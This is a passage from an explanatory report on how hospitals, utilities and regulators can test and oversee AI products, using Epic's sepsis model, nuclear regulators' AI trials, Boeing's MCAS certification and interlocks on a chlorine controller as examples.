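In 2018 Epic released a sepsis model as part of its record software, and hundreds of American hospitals turned it on. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

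Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model at their own hospital and published the results in 2021. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis, the model had an AUROC of 0.63. It alerted staff to only 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity). It raised no alert for about 83% of the patients without sepsis (its specificity), but because most patients didn't have sepsis, it still flagged nearly one patient in five.

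For 1,000 admissions, 70 of them with sepsis, those rates work out as follows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 23/181, or about 13%. (The Michigan team's figure was 12%, because slightly under 7% of its patients had sepsis.) Staff would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and would still get no warning for two thirds of the patients who had it.

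Many of the 23 correct alerts would also have given staff no new information. The Michigan team found 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or about five per 1,000 admissions. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient whose treatment was late.

### Why Epic got a better result

Singh gave two reasons in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, but the codes are an unreliable guide because hospitals bill in different ways. Epic had also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

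The model's inputs made this problem worse. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor suspected sepsis at 2:00 and ordered antibiotics, the order could make the patient's score jump at 2:15. A lenient test would count this as a correct prediction, though it's no use to the doctor. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe another evaluation in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

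The model's performance also varied with the patients a hospital treated. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Michigan's academic hospital probably treats many such patients, so other hospitals may have had better results.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and when it begins. A clinical safety officer who read Epic's figure would have seen an accurate result from an unhelpful test. The officer could have found the problem by asking when the test counted sepsis as having begun, which is more a medical question than a machine-learning one. Few people would think to ask that, but anyone at the hospital could have noticed that the alerts were usually wrong.

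### The revised model

The Michigan results are out of date for hospitals that have updated to the version Epic released in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

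| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 (calculated from the rows above) | 189 | 148 | 84 | 54 |

The new version did better than the old one at all four. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time a hospital that trusted the developer's figure would have been about right.

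It still wouldn't have known where to set the threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have missed many more of its sepsis cases. A good AUROC also didn't guarantee reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit, before a blood count was available. They made up 10% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The researchers excluded them because Epic had advised ignoring first-hour scores calculated without a blood count, which were unreliable. A hospital with a slow laboratory could expect many such patients, and its nurses would know this before any test began.

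Many hospitals may still be using the original version. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it and 95 used the new one.

### How a silent trial works

Wong and colleagues tested the new version while staff were acting on its alerts, which can distort the results. A doctor who sees an alert may order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis depended partly on those orders. An alert could therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, and so appear correct. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, so the distortion was probably small. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

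In a silent trial, the hospital runs the product on live data but hides the output from staff. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published advice on governing AI in healthcare and found silent monitoring among the recurring recommendations. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston, before the group decided whether to use Epic's new version. The last column below is a suggestion for how an ordinary hospital might divide the work.

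| Step | At Mass General Brigham | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what counts as a correct alert | Compared three standard definitions of sepsis | Clinicians |
| Work out how many patients to include | Used a published formula | Statistician |
| Connect the product and hide its scores | Stored a score every 15 minutes where clinicians couldn't see it | IT staff and supplier |
| Keep the product unchanged | Used one version from March to August 2024 | Supplier |
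| Check the records | Reviewed 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm the computer's labels | Nurses and doctors |
| Calculate the error rates | Analysed 198,494 visits | Statistician |
| Choose a threshold and decide whether to go live | Came after the trial | Clinicians and managers |

The model's AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition of sepsis. The product and the patients were the same each time, so a supplier could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. Under the definition Epic used to train the model, it caught 82% of sepsis cases at a balanced threshold, typically 3.4 hours before patients met the criteria. But it flagged 21% of visits, and only about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

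Choosing the definition is a job for clinicians, who know which patients they would want a warning about. The calculation isn't, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show. They analysed 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, also near Boston, where the new version was running silently without local adjustment. A patient who stays for five days gets 480 scores, and the researchers compared two ways of dealing with them:

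- Counting patients, they kept one score for each person. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every correct one.
- Counting predictions, they checked repeatedly through each stay whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

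The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. The gap isn't always this large. In a similar comparison by Wong and colleagues, using a 12-hour window, the AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.85. But a hospital without a statistician might not realise there are two ways to count, and would probably choose the one in the supplier's brochure.

A silent trial can't show whether the alerts help patients, because nobody acts on them. To find out, a hospital has to compare outcomes with and without the alerts, which is difficult to do well. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the old version. However, the study identified patients by billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no one's treatment improves.

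The water company could have the chlorine controller calculate doses without applying them while staff continued to set the real ones, then investigate every large disagreement between the two sets of doses. But the sensors would only measure water that the staff had dosed, so the company wouldn't see how the controller reacts to the results of its own mistakes. It would also need a supervised live trial with a strict limit on the dose.

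### How many patients are enough?

If 7% of admissions involve sepsis, a hospital needs about 1,430 admissions to get 100 cases. Suppose the product catches 70 of them, for an estimated sensitivity of 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%. To halve the margin, the hospital would need four times as many cases, or about 5,700 admissions.

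A hospital can measure false alarms much faster than missed cases, because most patients don't have sepsis. The same 1,430 admissions include 1,330 patients without sepsis, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about two percentage points. A few weeks of silent running might be enough to show that an alert would overwhelm the ward, but finding out how many sick patients it misses will take longer.

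Small hospitals may never see enough cases to test a product. Two of the hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' trial were critical access hospitals, which are very small and usually remote. Together they had 11,215 visits in five and a half months, including 102 cases of sepsis under the broadest definition but only 19 under the narrowest. With 19 cases, a measured sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the result could barely distinguish a good product from a poor one.

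Rare disasters are even harder to test for. Suppose the chlorine controller runs for 300 days without commanding a dangerous dose. If each day independently has a chance *p* of a dangerous dose, the chance of *n* safe days in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* days without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the daily failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 days, that is 1% a day, which would still allow three or four dangerous doses a year.

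To show by testing alone that the controller fails less than once in ten years, the company would have to run it for 30 years without a failure. It would take even longer if the days aren't really independent, and they aren't. The company would learn very little about how the controller handles a flood from 300 days without one. The triage tool has the same problem. If it makes no catastrophic mistakes with 1,430 patients, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as one in 480, or about 210 a year in a department with 100,000 annual visits.

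Local testing can't rule out rare errors like these, so the operator still needs its own hazard list and a hard limit on what the product can do.

### Which hospitals test their AI?

In a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, 61% of the 1,696 that used predictive models checked them for accuracy, according to MedTech Dive. News reports often give that figure as a share of all American hospitals, and say that 44% check their models for bias. Both figures come from the survey, which McDill (2025) describes in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes all 2,425 respondents as users. About 65% of hospitals had models, so roughly 40% of all hospitals both had them and checked their accuracy.

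Testing has since become more common. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that, among hospitals using predictive models, the share that had evaluated most or all of them for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. In 2024, 58% also monitored most or all of their models after installing them.

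Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 47% of the hospitals with models did all three for most or all of their models, while 33% did none of the three that consistently.

Resources make a large difference. These are the shares of model-using hospitals that tested most or all of their models for accuracy, according to Chang and colleagues:

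| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% |

The small fall among independent hospitals may be chance, but these hospitals clearly didn't share in the improvement. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals with higher profit margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test. Paige Nong, who led the analysis of the 2023 survey, told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may have been designed for very different patients. Those hospitals therefore have the most reason to test, but they are often the least able to do so.

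Even the higher figures may be too optimistic. The survey asked whether hospitals had evaluated models using data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its parent company had tested the model in a large city. It didn't ask how many patients a test included or whether anyone changed a decision because of it. One person, typically the chief information officer, usually answered for the whole hospital, and 15% of hospitals with models didn't know whether anyone had tested them for accuracy. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% to 17% in a year.

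More encouragingly, 66% of the hospitals with models reported in the 2024 survey that they had a special committee or task force accountable for evaluating them. But most hospitals named several accountable groups, and each may assume that another has done the checking, as with the Nimrod.

### Sharing the work

Much of the work of testing is the same for every operator. Suppose a statistician needs 20 days to design a sepsis trial and one more day to help each hospital run it. Thirty hospitals would need 630 days of a statistician's time if each designed its own trial, but only 50 if they shared one design.

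A regional or national laboratory could do this work once, using records from many hospitals. It could employ specialists that a rural hospital can't afford, compare competing products on the same patients, and collect enough cases to study children or rare conditions. With 1,000 sepsis cases instead of 100, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 70% shrinks from nine percentage points to about three.

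But the laboratory's result would be an average. A product that catches 70% of cases overall might catch 85% in one hospital and 55% in another. The right threshold for Epic's new version ranged from 14 to 37 across just four health systems. After local adjustment, each hospital also ends up with a slightly different model from the one the laboratory tested. A laboratory could reject bad products for everyone, but each hospital would still need a short silent trial to set its threshold and count its alerts.

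A central team can also write a software test kit that each hospital runs on its own records, returning only the totals. Wong and colleagues worked in much this way. Each of their four health systems analysed its own data, and no patient records moved between them. But these were large organisations with their own researchers. A small hospital would need a kit that its IT staff could install without help, and someone would have to map the hospital's names for tests and drugs to the ones the kit uses.

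Bielick and colleagues support both ideas. They call for networks in which similar hospitals pool their validation data, public infrastructure to support local testing, and ready-made testing tools from suppliers. They also ask whether a hospital that can't evaluate AI safely should be using it at all. This is a fair question about a tool that influences treatment, but strictly barring such hospitals from using AI could deprive rural patients of useful products because their hospital has no statistician. Pooling seems a better first step, particularly for independent hospitals, which have no parent company to do the testing.

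### When the supplier writes the test

Suppliers have the most obvious reason to build test kits, and they know their products best. But a supplier's test isn't independent just because hospital staff run it. The supplier still decides what counts as sepsis, when timing starts, which patients to leave out and whether to count patients or predictions. Each of these choices affected the results above, sometimes by enough to make a mediocre product look excellent, so honest and careful staff could run the kit perfectly and still get a misleading number.

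The exercise still has some value despite this objection, because the supplier can't choose the hospital's patients and would find it hard to hide how many alerts the product raises. If the kit reports 50 alerts a day, the charge nurse can use that figure whoever wrote the software. The figures to distrust are those that depend on the supplier's definitions, especially the AUROC and the sensitivity.

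A hospital can reduce this dependence by having its clinicians write down their own definition of a correct alert before they see the kit. They can also copy Mass General Brigham and check a few dozen records by hand, including those of patients the kit excluded. Ideally, a university or a group of hospitals would write the kit, and the supplier would only connect its product.

The hospital can also test the kit itself by asking IT staff to replace the product's scores with random numbers and run the kit again. Random numbers can't predict sepsis, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is 0.7, the method of counting is producing part of the apparent accuracy. This could happen if the kit keeps each patient's highest score and patients with sepsis have more scores than those without. Staff can do this check without understanding the product, but it won't reveal a poor definition of sepsis.

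The hospital's own staff may not be neutral either. A manager who has spent two years arguing for a product may be reluctant to report that it failed. It would help to agree on a passing score before the trial and to have someone outside the project calculate the result.

### Performance terms and updates

A hospital can put the passing score in the contract. For example, the supplier might promise that the product will catch at least 60% of sepsis cases in a silent trial while flagging no more than 10% of patients. The contract would have to define sepsis and state the method of counting and the number of cases, or the two sides could dispute the result.

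Chance would still affect the result. With 100 cases, a product that really catches 65% would fail the 60% test about one time in eight, and one that really catches only 55% would pass about 18% of the time. A failed test should therefore lead to a longer trial before anyone cancels the contract. The test is still much better evidence than most readers can get from a document. If those two products represent sound and unsound ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a product is sound by nearly 5 (0.875/0.183). Acceptance by the invented reader, who accepted 95% of sound products and 80% of unsound ones, multiplied those odds by only about 1.2.

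Small hospitals will struggle to negotiate such terms alone, but a group of hospitals that tests together could also negotiate together.

The contract should also require notice of every update and time to test it. After the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study switched to Epic's new version, the old one kept calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. A hospital could do the reverse and run each new version in the background while still using the current one. This needs fewer patients than two separate trials, because differences between the patients can't explain differences between the results.

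Performance can also decline without an update. Bielick and colleagues describe a study that followed four models for two and a half years and found a gradual decline, most noticeable at one year. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for every week of their trial and saw no decline, but the trial lasted less than six months. Repeating the test once a year seems a sensible minimum, with an extra test whenever the hospital changes its laboratory equipment or starts treating a new group of patients.

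### Reporting what goes wrong

Some failures are too rare for any one hospital to notice a pattern. Suppose a product makes a particular dangerous mistake with one patient in 100,000. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would see it about once every five years, and would probably blame bad luck. Across 500 such hospitals, it would happen 100 times a year. If staff reported only 5% of those cases to a central body, it would still receive five similar reports a year, which might be enough for someone to investigate.

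ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, now collects such reports. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reported in August that healthcare providers can use its network to report AI-related risks. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is needed. It lists weak monitoring of products already on the market among four critical gaps in American regulation of hospital AI.

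Reports can show that a kind of failure exists but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many patients the product handled. A product with no reports may be safe, or its users may not have recognised its mistakes. Staff are much more likely to report an absurd recommendation than an alert that never came, because a patient with missed sepsis looks like any other patient who got worse.

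A hospital has to search for those cases itself. Once a month, a nurse could take ten patients treated for sepsis and check whether the product had flagged each one before treatment began. After ten months, the hospital would have 100 cases, enough to estimate the product's sensitivity to within about nine percentage points, without hiring anyone.

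## How do utilities and regulators question evidence beyond their own expertise?

A hospital treats enough patients with sepsis to count a product's mistakes, but a nuclear plant can't learn about a safety system by waiting for it to fail. Its staff have to judge analysis by outsiders instead, sometimes in fields where they have little expertise. Britain's nuclear regulator checks that plant staff can do this. Regulators themselves also run short of specialists, and regulators in nuclear power, aviation and medicine have tried several ways to deal with the shortage.

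### What a nuclear site has to know for itself

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) inspects Britain's nuclear sites. It expects every site operator to be an intelligent customer, which the Nimrod project team failed to be. According to ONR's guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), an intelligent customer must know when it needs outside work, specify that work, set standards for it, supervise it, and decide whether to accept the result.

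An operator may pay a contractor to do a detailed analysis or even prepare the safety case. The operator's staff don't need to be able to do the analysis themselves, but they must be able to tell whether the contractor used the right data and assumptions, understand the limits of the result, and challenge it. They must also be able to lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator.

ONR considers it most secure for the operator to employ these people directly, but it also accepts contractors who go through the operator's training and work under its rules. The company that designed the plant can't fill this role, however much it knows. The operator remains responsible for safety whatever work it contracts out.

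Inspectors test this by asking about real work. They might ask how the operator wrote the specification, why it chose that contractor, and how it decided the result was good enough. They also check which posts carry these duties and what would happen if the only person with a rare skill left. An operator with an impressive policy could still fail if nobody on site could explain why it accepted a particular report.

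### Could a water company pass the same test for AI?

ONR has no authority over the American water company, but its questions would work well for the chlorine controller:

| Inspector's question | What a good answer would include | Who could give it |
|---|---|---|
| How did you know you needed outside help? | A list of questions that staff couldn't answer | Plant engineer, in part |
| How did you write the specification? | River conditions, chlorine limits, and what must happen if a sensor fails | Plant engineer |
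| Why did you choose this contractor? | Its past work on similar controllers, checked with other customers | Plant manager |
| How did you decide the work was good enough? | Where the test data came from, the error rates and their limits | Specialist |
| Can you explain the safety case yourselves? | Each step in plain language, including the weak ones | Plant engineer, after help from a specialist |

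The engineer could answer much of this without knowing machine learning. The first question is harder than it looks, because people often don't know what they have failed to ask. In the invented safety case, the engineer wouldn't have thought to ask how the supplier decided which sensor readings were false.

The company therefore needs regular access to someone who evaluates machine-learning systems, and ideally to two people in case one leaves. Nobody has set an official staffing level for this. If each specialist cost $150,000 a year, two would cost 10 cents a year per person in a company that serves 3 million people, and $100 per person in one that serves 3,000. About four fifths of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve 3,300 people or fewer.

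Twenty companies that each serve 3,000 people could share a team of four specialists for $10 per person served. Under ONR's approach, the specialists would have to learn each plant's procedures and answer to its managers, so a telephone helpline wouldn't be enough.

Nuclear companies are much larger, but they are short of these skills too. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) says the expertise needed to be an intelligent customer for AI is "currently limited" in the nuclear sector. It says operators should build enough of it to understand how a product can fail, and more where safety depends more heavily on the AI.

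### How nuclear regulators approach AI

In a 2023 pilot, ONR and the Environment Agency first explored with industry how to regulate AI. The pilot covered two examples, one of which was a robotic glovebox (a sealed box for handling dangerous material), according to ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023). World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that the regulators acknowledged having little established good practice to use as a benchmark.

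The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) then jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much they do without human involvement. Systems that rate high on both are the most worrying, because staff may not have time to check an output before it takes effect. An AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system could also do great harm, but the engineers have time to check its work.

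The paper acknowledges that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. Most AI systems are also too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of their safety. The regulators therefore look at what surrounds the AI. If a simpler, conventional system keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range, the AI's failures may do little harm.

This approach lets a regulator ask useful questions without understanding the model. The regulator can ask what the worst possible output is, what would stop that output from causing harm, and whether the safeguard depends on anything that the AI also depends on, all of which an experienced plant engineer can answer.

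ONR ran a second trial from September 2025 to March 2026, with a government grant of £261,028 (ONR, 2025). More than 20 people from ten organisations took part, according to ONR (2026), and they studied two applications in detail. In one, an AI system estimates the stiffness of radioactive sludge from video and advises staff how full to make a storage container. In the other, AI looks for defects in X-ray images of welds.

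The participants wrote parts of a mock safety case with three main claims: that the requirements were well enough defined, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them. The second claim takes a lot of work to support for the weld system. One AI component sorts the images into "cleared" and "with defects", another decides which defects need action, and a human radiographer checks only a sample of the decisions.

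The developers aim to show with 95% confidence that their system finds at least 90% of the defects that need action, a target ONR describes as the current industry standard. One way to do this is to test the system on 29 such defects and have it find them all, since a system that found only 90% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If it missed one, it would need to find 45 out of 46. Real examples are scarce, because good manufacturers produce few defects.

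The developers trained and tested the models only on images with defects, so the tests can't directly measure how often the system would raise a false alarm about a sound weld. Since most welds are sound, a radiographer could notice this gap without knowing machine learning.

The sample checks are also weaker than they seem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show defects that need action, and the system finds 90 of them. If the radiographer checks a random 5% of the cleared images, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the sample will include none of the 10 missed defects. The sample might reveal a system that had stopped working altogether, but not one that was slightly worse than promised.

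ONR found no fundamental reason why either application would be incompatible with existing regulation. It assessed only the concepts and approved neither, and it says its finding isn't a formal regulatory position. A separate team will judge any real application. ONR also suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as operators learn how often the AI makes mistakes.

### What to demand from a vendor

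Few utilities will ever take part in a trial with their regulator. For them, the most practical source is the December 2025 guidance for industrial plants from CISA and its partner agencies. It advises buyers to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If they still want AI, they should ask the vendor for several things beyond the disclosures mentioned earlier:

- a list of the product's software components, and where its AI models run
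- the option to run the product on site, without a constant connection to the vendor
- limits on how the vendor may use the plant's data, including for training
- the power to turn AI features off

Most of these demands require no expertise in AI. The plant supervisor can test the last one by turning the AI off on a quiet day and seeing whether the staff can still run the plant. The test would also show whether they had lost the manual skills they would need in an emergency, another of the agencies' concerns.

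CISA also advises operators to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional control. Otherwise, staff would have to decide what counts as poor performance while the problem was happening. The agencies are most definite about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

The guidance is voluntary, so a vendor can refuse to provide what it lists. A large electricity company might get everything on the list, but a town with one treatment works may have to accept the standard contract or find another product. The guidance also doesn't say how much evidence of accuracy is enough. It tells operators to understand how a system's false alarms compare with the number of real problems, which they may need help to do.

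### What Boeing's assessors let through

A regulator with too few specialists can rely on the manufacturer's. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees often know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, but the company whose designs they check pays their salaries.

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

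MCAS involved no machine learning, and its logic was simple enough for many engineers to understand. The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's appointed employees, including approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS. That assessment assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

Boeing tested this in a simulator by making the nose go down. After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that Boeing hadn't simulated the sensor failure that would cause the nose to drop in a real flight. A failed sensor also sets off other warnings, including a noisy shaking of the control column and alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots on the real flights had to find the cause amid all these warnings.

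More expertise at the FAA might have helped. A flight-controls engineer should have objected to a powerful system that relied on one sensor. But an ordinary airline pilot could have found the weak assumption by asking what the crew would see and hear if the sensor failed, and whether anyone had tested that failure in a simulator.

Better disclosure would probably have helped more. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but an international review found that information about it had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that weren't in close contact. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about when MCAS could operate. Congressional investigators found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic.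 They found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

Someone at the FAA could have seen that a test result of ten seconds contradicted an assumption of a few seconds without understanding aerodynamics, but they would have needed both figures. An operator or regulator can reduce the risk of missing such contradictions by naming one person who must read every document about a system and ask for a list of all changes since the last safety assessment. It can also ask the supplier for its failed tests as well as its successful ones.

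### Examining products together with their makers

Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, worked directly with developers in a pilot called the AI Airlock from May 2024 to March 2025. The pilot received 40 applications and accepted five companies, four of which finished. The agency's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes what it learned.

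Philips used a language model to write 4,000 artificial radiology reports for testing a product that summarises such reports. Another part of the test used a language model to judge the results. The agency concluded that this risked reinforcing errors instead of checking for them independently, a problem similar to that of the chlorine alarm, which the supplier tested against its own predictions. The agency also found that a language model had been trained on the hospital data behind the test, so the test wasn't fully independent.

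AutoMedica's product answers clinicians' questions using passages it looks up in official medical guidelines. Its 436 answers contained no invented information, while a model without the lookup invented information 23 times. That is a large improvement, but by the earlier rule for tests without a failure, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.7%. The agency warns that such errors may be too rare to appear before a product goes on sale.

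Newton's Tree makes software that monitors how other AI products perform in hospitals. The company reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found that clinicians at one of them tended to rely too heavily on the AI. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and experience all played a part. A regulator could have read the AI developer's entire technical file without discovering this, because the problem was in how the hospital used the product.

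The fourth company, OncoFlow, makes a tool that extracts information from patients' records for meetings about cancer treatment. When a detail such as the tumour's grade was missing, the tool wrote "Not Reported" instead of guessing. This made some summaries less complete, but it showed doctors the gaps, so they could look for the missing information or delay a decision.

The agency learned more from the pilot about gaps in its rules than about whether these products were safe. MHRA acknowledges that the Airlock team neither reviewed the companies' technical files nor had access to the test datasets. The companies were also unusually well prepared, because selection favoured those that already had data and a place to test. In an independent evaluation by the University of Nottingham, participants valued the wide range of experts but felt there was too little time to explore problems in depth.

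Working closely with a company could also make a regulator less willing to reject its product. ONR sensibly guards against this by using a separate team for later decisions. The slow pace of joint examination is a bigger obstacle. In the United States, the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. At the Airlock's pace of four products in ten months, examining 1,000 would take about 200 years. Joint work is therefore best for finding problems that affect many products, which the regulator can then cover in its guidance.

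### Where a regulator can find specialists

The most obvious solution is to hire specialists. A regulator's own staff can build up experience across many products, and they don't depend on the companies they regulate for work. But regulators compete for specialists with technology companies that can pay much more, and governments can cut their jobs. In February 2025 the US government dismissed many recently hired FDA employees, including reviewers of medical devices, and within days asked some of them to return. In March, the health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said it would spare reviewers and inspectors. These events give specialists a reason to hesitate before joining, though they don't show how many AI specialists the FDA has now.

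British regulators have had similar difficulties. The AI and Digital Healthcare Group, a team of clinicians and researchers in Birmingham, told Parliament several years ago that the medicines regulator's software team was small but highly respected. It added that the regulator's funding for devices had fallen in relative terms and that many of its international experts had left. Most manufacturers were waiting more than a year for certification by outside bodies.

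Regulators can also share experts. ONR invited the regulators of workplace safety, the environment and defence nuclear sites into its second trial, and heard how the medical and car industries handle AI. A specialist who has learned to look for training data in a test set can do so with weld data as easily as with sepsis data, but would still need help from someone who knows welds. Conclusions are harder to share, because the law and the setting differ. The three nuclear regulators say that if one of them accepts an AI system, the others won't necessarily do the same.

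Another option is to pay outside experts. ONR commissioned two research reports on AI from Adelard, a safety consultancy, and planned to hire a contractor with AI expertise for its second trial. ONR's funding bid, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), required the contractor to be commercially neutral. ONR also wanted the contractor to have experience of supporting the government's "pro-innovation growth agenda", so the most sceptical candidates might not apply.

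Hiring outside reviewers works best when the regulator chooses them and pays them the same whatever they conclude, as in the Gujarat experiment. The regulator also needs to be an intelligent customer, with staff who can specify the work and challenge the answer. A regulator with no AI specialists would have trouble telling whether a confident reviewer was competent.

Money limits all of these options. The grant for ONR's second trial works out at about £130,000 for each of the two applications, and under the bid, industry partners would pay their own costs. ONR says relying on competitive government grants could prevent it from running trials when the industry needs them. It is considering asking the industry to pay, or offering a shorter exercise, early in a product's development, to check only for fundamental flaws.

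### A safeguard that works whatever the AI does

Specialists can find flaws in an AI system, but they can't calculate how likely it is to fail. Research that ONR commissioned similarly concluded that there aren't yet suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure would have serious consequences. It also concluded that companies can still use AI in many nuclear applications if they combine it with conventional technology.

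One such technology is an interlock, which physically prevents a machine from doing something dangerous unless certain conditions are met. For example, opening a microwave oven's door releases switches that cut the power, so the oven can't heat anything even if its software commands it to.

The water company could fit an interlock to its chlorine pump:

1. A second chlorine sensor, separate from the one the AI uses, measures the treated water.
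2. The pump receives power through a switch that stays closed only while this sensor reads below 4 milligrams per litre.
3. If the reading reaches 4, or the sensor loses power, the switch opens and the pump stops.
4. The pump can't restart until a member of staff resets the switch by hand.

The AI has no connection to the switch, so no command from it can keep the pump running. Staff can test the interlock by putting the sensor in a strong chlorine solution and checking that the pump stops. They don't need to know how the AI works, and the test remains valid after the supplier updates the model.

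This greatly reduces what the company has to know about the AI. Suppose the interlock fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. As before, 300 safe days of testing would show only that the AI commands an overdose less than about once in 100 days. But if the AI and the interlock fail independently, an overdose would get through less than about once in 100,000 days, or 270 years. Even if the AI commanded an overdose every day, one would get through only about once in three years. That would still be unacceptable, but staff would notice the pump stopping every day long before then.

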